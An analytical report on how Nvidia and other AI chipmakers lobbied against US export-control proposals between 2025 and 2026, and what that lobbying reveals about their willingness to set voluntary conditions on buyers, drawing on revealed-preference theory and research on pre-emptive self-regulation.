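# What AI chipmakers' lobbying against export rules shows about their willingness to set conditions on buyers

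## The suppliers, the rules they fought, and the idea of revealed preference

Advanced AI systems train and run on specialised processors, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of them. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most capable chips, mainly to keep them out of China. Several proposals since January 2025 would have gone further by capping exports to most of the world, giving American customers the right to buy first, or requiring chipmakers to track where their products end up. Nvidia, other chipmakers and their trade association fought these proposals. Their campaigns are also evidence, though it needs careful interpretation, about whether the suppliers would set conditions on their customers if nobody made them.

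### From the designer to the user

Nvidia first made graphics cards for video games, and its AI chips are still called graphics processing units (GPUs). Its closest American competitor is Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Intel also sells AI processors, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) lobbies for the American chip industry.

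In April 2025 the US government began to require licences to sell Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion and AMD one of up to about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The charges cover unsold stock and purchase commitments, so they are only a rough guide to how much larger Nvidia's business in China was than AMD's. China had still been a large market for Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that export controls had cut the company's share there from 95% to 50%, according to Burke and Benson's timeline of US chip controls for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus. By August 2026 Nvidia put its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres near zero, The Standard reported.

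Nvidia designs chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into computers, which a cloud company or another data-centre owner installs. The firm that trains or runs an AI model may own none of this equipment and instead rent time on it, often from a neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI computing. There can therefore be several contracts between Nvidia and the user, and every company in between would have to pass on any condition Nvidia wanted to place on that user.

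Billing addresses alone can also mislead a seller about where its chips go. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2025 by billing address, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%, according to the company's annual report, which Burke and Benson quote.

### How export controls work

The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) describes the legal basis for export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports for security and foreign policy reasons. The president acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. A company must get a licence before sending an item on BIS's control list to a restricted destination. Re-exporting the item from one foreign country to another, or transferring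 it to someone else within a country, can also require a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people that exporters need a licence to supply. It judges licence applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two trade lawyers, describe guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the receiving office is elsewhere.

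Export controls leave suppliers room to manoeuvre in two ways. First, the controls depend on technical thresholds, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that fell just below them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the A800 and H800, which followed the 2022 controls, and the H20, which followed those of 2023. Second, an exporter's liability for what happens to a chip after the sale depends on "knowledge", which the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) defines as including awareness of a high probability. A supplier that asks its customers few questions therefore knows less, though deliberate ignorance is no defence.

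Diversion is the movement of lawfully exported chips to a prohibited place or user. Its scale is in dispute. Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but two months later the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips into China (both in Burke and Benson's timeline). *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column in The Business Times, cites a congressman as saying that Huang accepted in a closed session on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

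Remote access means using chips through a rented cloud service without possessing them. For years this was largely outside the rules, because BIS had advised that a company renting out computing ships nothing to the user, a position quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must also carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks by asking who the data centre's customers are, and if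 the data centre cannot or will not answer, they must resolve the matter before shipping. Since the law now requires these checks, they can no longer be counted as wholly voluntary.

### The record from January 2025 to December 2026

The entries up to August 2025 follow Burke and Benson's timeline.

- 13 January 2025: BIS announces the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into tiers and caps chip exports to most of them. Nvidia denounces it.
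- 15 April 2025: Nvidia discloses that it now needs a licence to sell the H20 in China.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- 15 May 2025: Members of the House from both parties introduce the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are.
- 5 August 2025: Nvidia publishes a post rejecting "kill switches" (remote shut-off mechanisms) and backdoors in its chips.
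- 10 August 2025: The Financial Times reports that Nvidia and AMD will pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences.
- 3 December 2025: Huang meets President Trump and Republican senators. The same day Bloomberg reports that Congress will leave curbs on chip sales out of the annual defence bill, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first, drops out.
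- 4 December 2025: Six senators introduce the SAFE Chips Act, which would block licences for stronger chips for at least 30 months.
- December 2025: Trump says that Nvidia may sell its H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% fee, as Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports.
- 15 January 2026: BIS publishes the rule that opens such sales to case-by-case review.
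- 31 May 2026: BIS issues its guidance on Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.
- Early November 2026: Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.
- Mid-November 2026: Huang resigns after press reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer under investigation for diversion. Megaspeed says that it complies with the law. Nvidia reinstates him before the month is out.
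- 16 November 2026: BIS files the remote-access rule, which also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. It takes effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Nvidia says that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring data-centre chips, which can report their identity and location. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, covers the announcement.
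- 1 and 2 December 2026: Huang and then Nvidia's general counsel answer questions from two House committees behind closed doors.
- 3 December 2026: Huang appears at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, which WKNO's *WATCH LIVE* (2026) previews.

At the start of December 2026, three bills were still pending: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over advanced chip exports; and the Remote Access Security Act, which would strengthen the legal basis for the Commerce Department's authority over rented computing. The Standard reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach such proposals to the defence bill. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, names AMD, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies besides Nvidia that the measures could hurt.

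### What a choice can reveal

Economists use the term revealed preference for what people's actions show they want, as opposed to stated preference, which is what they say they want. The idea dates to 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without asking them what they like or guessing how much satisfaction they get.

A purchase reveals a preference only over alternatives the shopper could have afforded. Suppose a shopper buys a bundle of goods *x* at prices *p*. If another bundle *y* would have cost no more at those prices (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*), the purchase reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. Someone who spends $6 on apples when a box of cherries costs $5 has revealed a preference for the apples. An observer could not infer that preference if the cherries cost $9. Samuelson added a consistency requirement that a shopper who has revealed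 a preference for *x* over *y* should never pick *y* when *x* is also affordable. If that happens, either the shopper's tastes have changed or the observer has misjudged the options.

Votes and campaigns are also choices, but among different options. Suppose the residents of an apartment building vote on whether to fine anyone who plays music after ten at night, and one resident votes no. She may like loud music at midnight, or she may switch hers off at nine and dislike fines. Her vote doesn't show which, because the choice was only whether to have the rule. A neighbour would learn more about her habits by listening for her music after ten.

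Lobbying over chips has the same structure, because outsiders see whether a company fights, accepts or supports a law, while the question here is whether it sets conditions on its buyers. A company that campaigns against a bill reveals that it expected to do better without the bill, by enough to justify the cost of the campaign. That doesn't show what it would ask of its customers by choice. A law usually bundles many terms, and the company may object to only one of them. A law also brings penalties, and the company cannot repeal it, whereas a supplier can write its own condition, enforce it as gently as it likes and drop it next year. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that ignore its new requirement.

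The lobbying is still relevant, because a US law would bind AMD as well as Nvidia, while a supplier that acts alone risks losing the customer to its competitor. A company that resists a burden its American rivals would share might be even less willing to carry it alone. (Huawei would not be bound in either case.) Opposition to a law is therefore some evidence of unwillingness to set conditions, but weaker evidence than a decision about an actual customer. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia says it made such a decision in June 2025, when it stopped new shipments to Megaspeed even though the Commerce Department had not blacklisted that company.

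Samuelson's consistency requirement is also relevant to Nvidia's change between 2025 and late 2026. Nvidia objected to building controls into its chips in August 2025, then made location-reporting software compulsory for some customers in November 2026. The two measures differ technically, and Nvidia's options had also changed by then, because a new rule was in force, Congress was threatening more, and the company's chief executive was about to testify. In his prepared statement for the Senate, however, Huang suggested that he had changed his mind, saying he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Nvidia's preferences changed or only its options did, and a statement prepared for a hostile committee is weak evidence on that question.

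### Five kinds of buyer condition

A buyer condition is any requirement that a customer must meet to get or keep chips. It is voluntary if no law, rule or licence requires the supplier to set it. A company might accept one kind of condition while fighting another. Some conditions concern the customer's nationality, its owners or its presence on a government list. Others concern where the chips are located, or who rents them once a data centre has installed them. Others determine who is served first when supply is short. The last kind, safety conditions, concerns how the buyer develops or deploys AI, for example whether it tests a model for dangerous abilities before release.

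The table sorts the main disputed measures by these kinds. It leaves out the Match Act, another pending bill, because that bill covers chipmaking equipment and would not directly restrict Nvidia's sales. The chipmakers did not oppose every measure in the table. The H200 rule loosened controls, and Huang had urged the White House to allow advanced chip sales to China, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Nvidia also said in November 2026 that it would implement the remote-access rule and support legislation to authorise it, according to TechRadar.

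| Measure | Who buys | Where the chips stand | Who rents them | Who is served first | How the buyer develops AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| H20 and MI308 licences (April 2025) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chip Security Act | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| GAIN AI Act | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| SAFE Chips Act | Yes | No | No | No | No |
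| AI Overwatch Act | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| H200 rule (January 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. The Chip Security Act covers chips' location, but its purpose is to catch chips that reach the wrong user. The Diffusion Rule's country tiers combine the buyer's identity and the place of delivery.

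The last column needs the most caution because a few provisions come close to setting safety conditions. The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work), and the Congressional Research Service described its aim as a secure ecosystem of data centres. The H200 rule keeps existing controls on end uses and end users. The remote-access rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. These provisions concern security or purpose. None of them would require a customer to test its models, report accidents or follow any particular safety practice, so a chipmaker that fought one of these measures was not fighting a safety condition.

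## Three readings of the lobbying

A company's lobbying against a law can show different things about its willingness to set voluntary conditions, depending on why it fought the law. The unwillingness reading is that chip suppliers resist any condition that reduces their sales or freedom. The bad-law reading is that they object to particular government mandates, not to buyer conditions as such. The pressure reading is that they oppose laws and adopt voluntary conditions for the same reason, to limit what the government imposes, so their conduct depends on the threat of regulation.

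The politicians, companies and analysts quoted below don't use these labels, which are this report's own. Most of them were arguing about whether China should get American chips, not about AI safety conditions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, separated the two subjects at the hearing of 3 December 2026. In her opening statement, included in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she called for limits on AI development. She then said that whatever Americans think of AI regulation, none she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology. The premises of the arguments below come mostly from the people quoted, but the conclusions about voluntary conditions are extensions that few of them have drawn.

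### Unwillingness

The argument for reading the lobbying as unwillingness to set conditions on buyers is that a company that spends money and political capital fighting even mild requirements won't voluntarily take on more burdensome ones.

1. A company campaigns against a duty only if it expects the duty to cost more than the campaign.
2. Nvidia and its trade association campaigned against duties that were mild.
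3. A voluntary condition would often cost a supplier more than a legal duty, because its competitors wouldn't have to share the burden.
4. Therefore suppliers will not set costly conditions on their buyers unless someone makes them.

Most of the dispute is about whether the duties were mild. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy advocacy group, argued in a letter to Senate leaders that the duties in the GAIN AI Act were mild. Under the bill, as the group described it, chip sellers would have to meet American demand before selling to "countries of concern" such as China and Russia, but exports to allies would not be affected. Nvidia had said that chips were not scarce. The group replied that, if so, the company could fill every American order and still sell to China as before, so it would lose no sales under the bill. The group also quoted Huang telling investors in August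 2025 that Nvidia had sold out of its H100 and H200 chips. If he was right, there was a shortage for the bill to address.

This is a good argument against Nvidia's stated reason but weaker evidence of its motive. Even with plenty of chips, the company would have had to make certifications that a regulator could dispute. The bill may also have been stricter than the letter suggests. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quotes a policy statement in the bill about restricting exports to "foreign entities" in general while American buyers are waiting.

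Supporters of the Chip Security Act make a similar case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that chipmakers could choose any feasible way to verify where a chip is, possibly including on-site inspection. Nvidia has objected to kill switches, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require them. The bill doesn't require geofencing either, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. If these groups describe the bill correctly, Nvidia's best-known objection was to a requirement the bill did not contain.

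The critics in Congress talk more about motive. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* notes that Warren had criticised Huang for lobbying to kill the GAIN AI Act. At the hearing she told him he obviously did not care about Americans' safety and security as long as he was making money, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored both the GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act with her. Their joint statement in November 2026, quoted in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), was about closing off the ways China gets advanced chips. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, came closer to the subject of voluntary conduct when he asked, in Hendrix's transcript, whether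 companies can hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". But he was asking about obedience to export law, and he left the question open.

Critics also sometimes attribute to Nvidia an argument that someone else made. In January 2026 the activist Laura Loomer attacked the AI Overwatch Act for taking power over exports away from President Trump. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, called such criticism "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points". His accusation doesn't show that Nvidia supplied the argument.

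Some critics focus less on the lobbying than on how Nvidia dealt with its customers. After the Financial Times reported large-scale smuggling in 2025, ARI asked Congress to examine whether Nvidia had done enough to prevent or report it (MacKenzie, *ARI urges congressional chairs to hold hearing on chip smuggling*). In a June 2026 letter, Warren questioned whether Nvidia's board was properly overseeing export compliance, citing Justice Department cases that included $510 million in diverted servers (summarised by the Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A supplier that was careless about legally required checks would be unlikely to volunteer stricter ones. But the smuggling alone doesn't show that Nvidia was careless. A person familiar with the Justice Department's smuggling investigations said that Nvidia is cooperating and is not a target (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*,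 2026).

### Bad law

Nvidia, its trade association the SIA and several outside analysts explain the same campaigns by the faults of the proposals.

1. Suppliers accept that the government decides who may buy American chips, and they comply with its decisions.
2. The measures they fought would have handed markets to foreign rivals while doing little for national security.
3. A company can oppose a law for that reason and still be willing to set conditions on its buyers.
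4. Therefore the lobbying does not show that suppliers are unwilling to set conditions.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate committee that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". He also said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He had taken much the same position a year earlier, when he supported export control and said that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). On the same lobbying visit, he criticised the GAIN AI Act, which would have made that priority a legal duty, and expressed relief at reports that lawmakers had dropped it, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. These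 positions are consistent if he objected to how the bill would have worked.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) explains what that trouble might be. The Senate version gave American buyers a right of first refusal on chips that a seller had agreed to sell to a customer in a country of concern. Suppose a Chinese cloud company negotiates for months to buy 10,000 chips, and an American company then takes them. The next Chinese buyer knows it could lose its deal in the same way, so it may offer less or go to Huawei. The seller would also have had to give public notice of such deals, which foreign chipmakers could have used in their own negotiations.

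The seller also had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and could not "reasonably foresee" that the sale would cause one in the next 12 months. The bill defined a backlog in terms of standard delivery times. As Brookings notes, a cautious company and an aggressive regulator could disagree about what was standard, and a delay at an outside factory could create a backlog the chip designer could not prevent. A regulator might later decide that the designer should have foreseen it.

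Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, makes a broader case in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He accepts that there was a consensus in 2022 for some controls on national security grounds, but objects that the bill would ration older chips that posed no security threat to favour American customers, which he calls protectionism. He adds that licensing paperwork would slow deliveries and that lost foreign revenue would leave chipmakers with less to spend on new designs.

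Howell relies on assurances from Nvidia and a White House official for his claim that American buyers faced no shortage, but Huang's remark to investors counts against both. Brookings separately supports the claim by quoting Amazon and Microsoft executives, who said in October 2025 that a lack of electricity or data-centre space was limiting them more than a lack of chips. This evidence also partly supports ARI's argument, because if American companies lacked the power to run more chips, few would have used a right to buy more, and Nvidia would have lost fewer sales as a result. The objection would then rest on the public notice, the uncertainty for Chinese buyers and the risk of a dispute with the regulator.

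The industry's main argument against location tracking has been about trust. The SIA said that rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia treats backdoors and location tracking as one problem, because either could make overseas customers suspicious and reduce its market share. This would explain why Nvidia might oppose even a bill that forbids kill switches.

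The trust argument supports the bad-law reading only if customers would object less to a tracker required by the supplier than to one required by the US government. If foreign buyers would distrust any American tracker, the industry's objection is to the condition itself and would apply equally if chipmakers set it voluntarily.

Even if the bad-law reading is correct, it would remove one reason to expect suppliers to refuse to set conditions, without showing that they are willing to set them. A company that opposes a bad law could still set its own conditions, but it might not. Huang's promise to comply with policy is consistent with asking buyers for only what the law requires. A supplier might also think that deciding who is a safe customer is the government's job.

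### Pressure

Political economists who study self-regulation use the term pre-emption for adopting a voluntary measure to make a stricter compulsory one less likely. The same motive, avoiding stricter rules, could explain why a company campaigns against a bill and later does part of what the bill would have required.

1. Suppliers want to keep control over what they sell and to whom.
2. Lobbying can make a restrictive law less likely, and so can a voluntary measure that meets some of lawmakers' concerns.
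3. A voluntary measure has a cost, so it is worth adopting for this purpose only when the threat of a law is serious.
4. Therefore suppliers will oppose laws throughout, and will add voluntary conditions when the threat rises.

The threat of a law can make a voluntary measure the cheaper choice for a supplier. Suppose the law would cost the supplier *L* and the measure would cost *V*. Let *p* be the probability that the law passes if the supplier does nothing, and *q* the lower probability if it adopts the measure. The expected cost is *pL* if the supplier does nothing and *V + qL* if it adopts the measure, so adopting it is cheaper when *V* is less than (*p − q*)*L*.

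In an invented case, the law would cost a supplier $1 billion and the measure would cost it $50 million. If the measure cuts the law's chances from 60% to 50%, it saves $100 million on average, twice what it costs. If the law had only a 4% chance to begin with, even removing the risk completely would save just $40 million on average, so a supplier with the same attitude to its customers would do better to skip the measure.

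The limits that Nvidia reportedly placed on cloud companies in 2026 are the best candidate for this kind of behaviour. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* relays a Financial Times report, citing five people, that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The requirement applied only to future contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that a similar limit predated the Commerce Department's announcement of its remote-access rule on 16 November, and that companies selling Nvidia's chips told neoclouds after the announcement to exclude Chinese customers altogether. If both reports are right, the conditions became much stricter after the rule was announced.

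By then Congress was a serious threat too. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, The Korea Times reported on 11 November, and the Democrats had just won control of Congress. In early December the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Because he is a campaigner, his figure is better evidence of how campaigners saw the threat than of the true odds.

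The timing of Nvidia's new customer requirements doesn't by itself show that the company was trying to head off a law. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* says it is unclear whether Nvidia had planned the requirements or was reacting to scrutiny. Nvidia was also warning customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal risk, and a supplier that expects new rules might change its contracts early to avoid trouble later rather than to prevent them.

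Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026, which made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, can also support more than one reading. In it, the company said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set "appropriate limits" on exports to countries of concern, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The Standard called this openness to limits a notable shift and said the tracking requirement might ease some lawmakers' concerns. On the pressure reading, the company gave ground when it had little choice. Huang could reply that he had always left policy to the government. Nvidia's support for legislation to authorise the remote-access rule is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it was trying to prevent laws, unless it hoped to influence their terms.

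The pressure reading may be hard to test, since both fighting a rule and adopting a condition can count as evidence for it. Evidence against it could include a costly condition that a supplier adopted when no law was expected, or a condition that it kept and enforced after the threat of a law had passed.

### Where the readings part

Holders of the three readings can agree on most of what happened and still disagree on four questions.

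Suppliers may object to export rules because they would lose sales or because they would have to set conditions on buyers. A cap on exports removes sales directly, whereas a duty to check a customer's identity may leave most sales intact. Fighting caps but accepting checks would support the bad-law reading, while also fighting checks that would lose them few sales would support the unwillingness reading. *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Nvidia was resisting know-your-customer terms on its H200 sales to China, which makes that case especially useful. The two kinds of objection overlap, because a supplier that insists on knowing who uses its chips loses the sale when a customer won't say.

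Chipmakers may be unable to police their buyers, or they may be unwilling to. Huang told the Senate committee that no company alone can stop smuggling. When Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked about Nvidia's fast-growing business in Singapore, Huang answered that knowing his customers' customers was harder. "Were you even trying?" McCormick replied, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). If suppliers can't see far enough down the chain, their objections to a tracking duty may be sincere, but they would have the same difficulty enforcing their own conditions. If they had workable means and didn't use them, the unwillingness reading looks more plausible. A supplier can also be unable to check today because it chose not to build the means earlier, so what it could have done then matters as well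 as what it can do now.

The most direct test is whether suppliers set conditions when no law requires it. If the unwillingness reading is right, such conditions should be rare, cost suppliers little or be poorly enforced. If the bad-law reading is right, suppliers might set serious conditions even when no legislation is close. If the pressure reading is right, conditions should appear when legislation is close and weaken when it becomes less likely. The timing of conditions therefore matters as much as their content, and conditions from November 2026 are too recent to show whether they will last.

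Chipmakers' conduct on export conditions may not predict their conduct on safety conditions. Both kinds of condition may require a supplier to investigate a customer, write terms into a contract and refuse a sale. But the export measures were aimed mainly at keeping chips from China, while a safety condition could apply to the American AI developers that the GAIN AI Act was meant to give priority in buying chips. A supplier might be willing to turn away a suspected smuggler but not to tell one of its largest customers how to test a model. Or it might find safety conditions easier to accept than export conditions, if it could keep selling to everyone who met them.

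## What research on other industries says about lobbying and voluntary rules

Chipmakers haven't been setting conditions on their buyers long enough to show which of the three readings is right, but other industries have longer records. Political scientists and economists have studied how companies behave when a law threatens them, mostly in disputes over pensions and pollution. Their findings help predict how chipmakers would behave under each reading.

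### What companies want and what they accept

In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) examine employers' role in creating the American welfare state. They warn that a company's position on a bill may be an "induced" or "strategic" preference, meaning the best result it thinks it can get in the circumstances, which may be quite different from what it would choose if it were unconstrained.

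Suppose a company would prefer no rule, would accept a licence requirement, and most wants to avoid a ban. If lawmakers are debating only the licence and the ban, the company will support the licence. Its support shows that it prefers a licence to a ban, but not that it wanted a licence, because a choice reveals preferences only among the available options. Hacker and Pierson add that the earlier contest over which options lawmakers consider is often more important.

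Hacker and Pierson's main example is the Social Security Act of 1935, which introduced compulsory old-age and unemployment insurance, paid for partly by payroll taxes. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who sat on an advisory council for the plan, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it. Hacker and Pierson argue that many even of those employers supported the act because they feared something worse.

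A company may oppose a mild rule because of what it expects to come next, even if it has little objection to the rule itself. In the early twentieth century, many American employers tolerated mild state laws that limited women's working hours but fought national legislation because they feared it would lead to federal intervention elsewhere. The argument that chipmakers are unwilling to set conditions on buyers relies on the claim that they fought mild duties, but if they did, it might have been for a similar reason.

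Companies sometimes want a law that requires what they will not do on their own. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers about automatic compensation for industrial accidents, and 95% were in favour, though few had the resources to set up such schemes privately. A company's support for a law, like its opposition, is therefore a poor guide to what it will do voluntarily.

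Business attitudes also shift after a law passes. Most business representatives opposed Wisconsin's unemployment insurance bill, but employers there soon came to support the law, partly because neighbouring states were considering more expensive plans. Hacker and Pierson suggest that such shifts may happen because companies decide that repeal is hopeless, win changes that soften the law, or genuinely change their minds. Companies that the law hurt may also go out of business while others grow.

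Nvidia's support in November 2026 for legislation to authorise the remote-access rule fits more than one of these explanations. To tell such explanations apart, Hacker and Pierson recommend studying a long period, because what a group wanted before it came under pressure helps to explain what it accepted afterwards. What chipmakers said or did when no new law was close is therefore better evidence of what they want than their statements of late 2026.

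### How a voluntary measure can head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how companies pre-empt regulation by regulating themselves. The model draws on the theory of how an established company keeps new competitors out of its market. In this case the potential entrants are citizens, who may spend time and money to "enter" politics and demand regulation.

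The reasoning runs as follows, with invented figures.

1. Pollution does citizens 10 units of harm. A law would cut the harm to 2, a gain of 8.
2. Campaigning for the law would cost citizens 5 units. The gain is larger than the cost, so they will campaign if companies do nothing.
3. Companies see this coming and cut the harm to 6 by themselves.
4. The law would now bring a further gain of only 4, which is less than the cost of campaigning. Citizens stay at home and no law passes.

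The companies did much less than the law would have required. Anything that brought the harm below 7 would have been enough to prevent a campaign. If campaigning had cost citizens 2 units, companies would have had to bring the harm below 4. If it had cost 9, citizens would never have campaigned, so companies would have had no reason to act. Voluntary restraint in this model is therefore strictest where opponents can organise at low cost.

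Citizens don't necessarily lose from this. In the example they end up with 6 units of harm, whereas a successful campaign would have left them with 2 units of harm and 5 in campaign costs. Companies in this model deter citizens from campaigning by making them better off, whereas an established company usually keeps out a competitor by making entry unprofitable.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on American data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat rose. The evidence is indirect, since people who join conservation groups may also pressure companies as neighbours, customers or employees.

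The rule given earlier for the pressure reading is a simpler version of this model. A company gains from a voluntary measure when (*p − q*)*L* is greater than *V*, where *p − q* is the fall in the law's chances, *L* is the law's cost to the company, and *V* is the measure's cost. With invented figures of 10 for *L* and 1 for *V*, a fall from 50% to 30% saves an expected 2 and justifies the measure, but a fall from 5% to zero saves only 0.5 and does not.

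The same company can also have good reason to lobby against the law. Suppose the law initially has a 70% chance of passing, lobbying costs 0.5, and lobbying and the voluntary measure each lower that chance by 20 percentage points.

| What the company does | Chance of the law | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 7 |
| Adopts the measure only | 50% | 6 |
| Lobbies only | 50% | 5.5 |
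| Lobbies and adopts the measure | 30% | 4.5 |

The company spends least by both lobbying and adopting the voluntary measure. A company can therefore fight a tracking bill and then require customers to run tracking software without having changed its mind. But if lobbying alone had cut the law's chances to 5%, the voluntary measure would not have been worth adopting, because it would have cost 1 and saved only 0.5. On the pressure reading, then, a successful campaign against a bill should make voluntary conditions less likely.

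In a later paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a company, activists and a regulator over time. When there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, and activists start and continue boycotts to make those rules more likely. Without a regulator, the company acts to prevent or end a boycott. The journal version adds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

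A voluntary scheme can also be a sign that the threat of a law is weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) considers programmes in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Lyon argues that governments may turn to these programmes when political opposition has made a tax impossible. If so, companies that join have already avoided the tax, and their joining is weak evidence of what they would do under pressure.

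Innes and Sam (2008), writing about voluntary pollution cuts, list several reasons besides pre-emption for a company to restrain itself. It may hope to avoid legal liability or a boycott, or to be inspected less often. It may even want stricter rules, if they would cost its competitors more. A chip supplier under investigation for diversion could have most of these motives.

### Whether voluntary rules reduce the demand for laws

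Voluntary rules can prevent a law only if people who want the law settle for less. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on American voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

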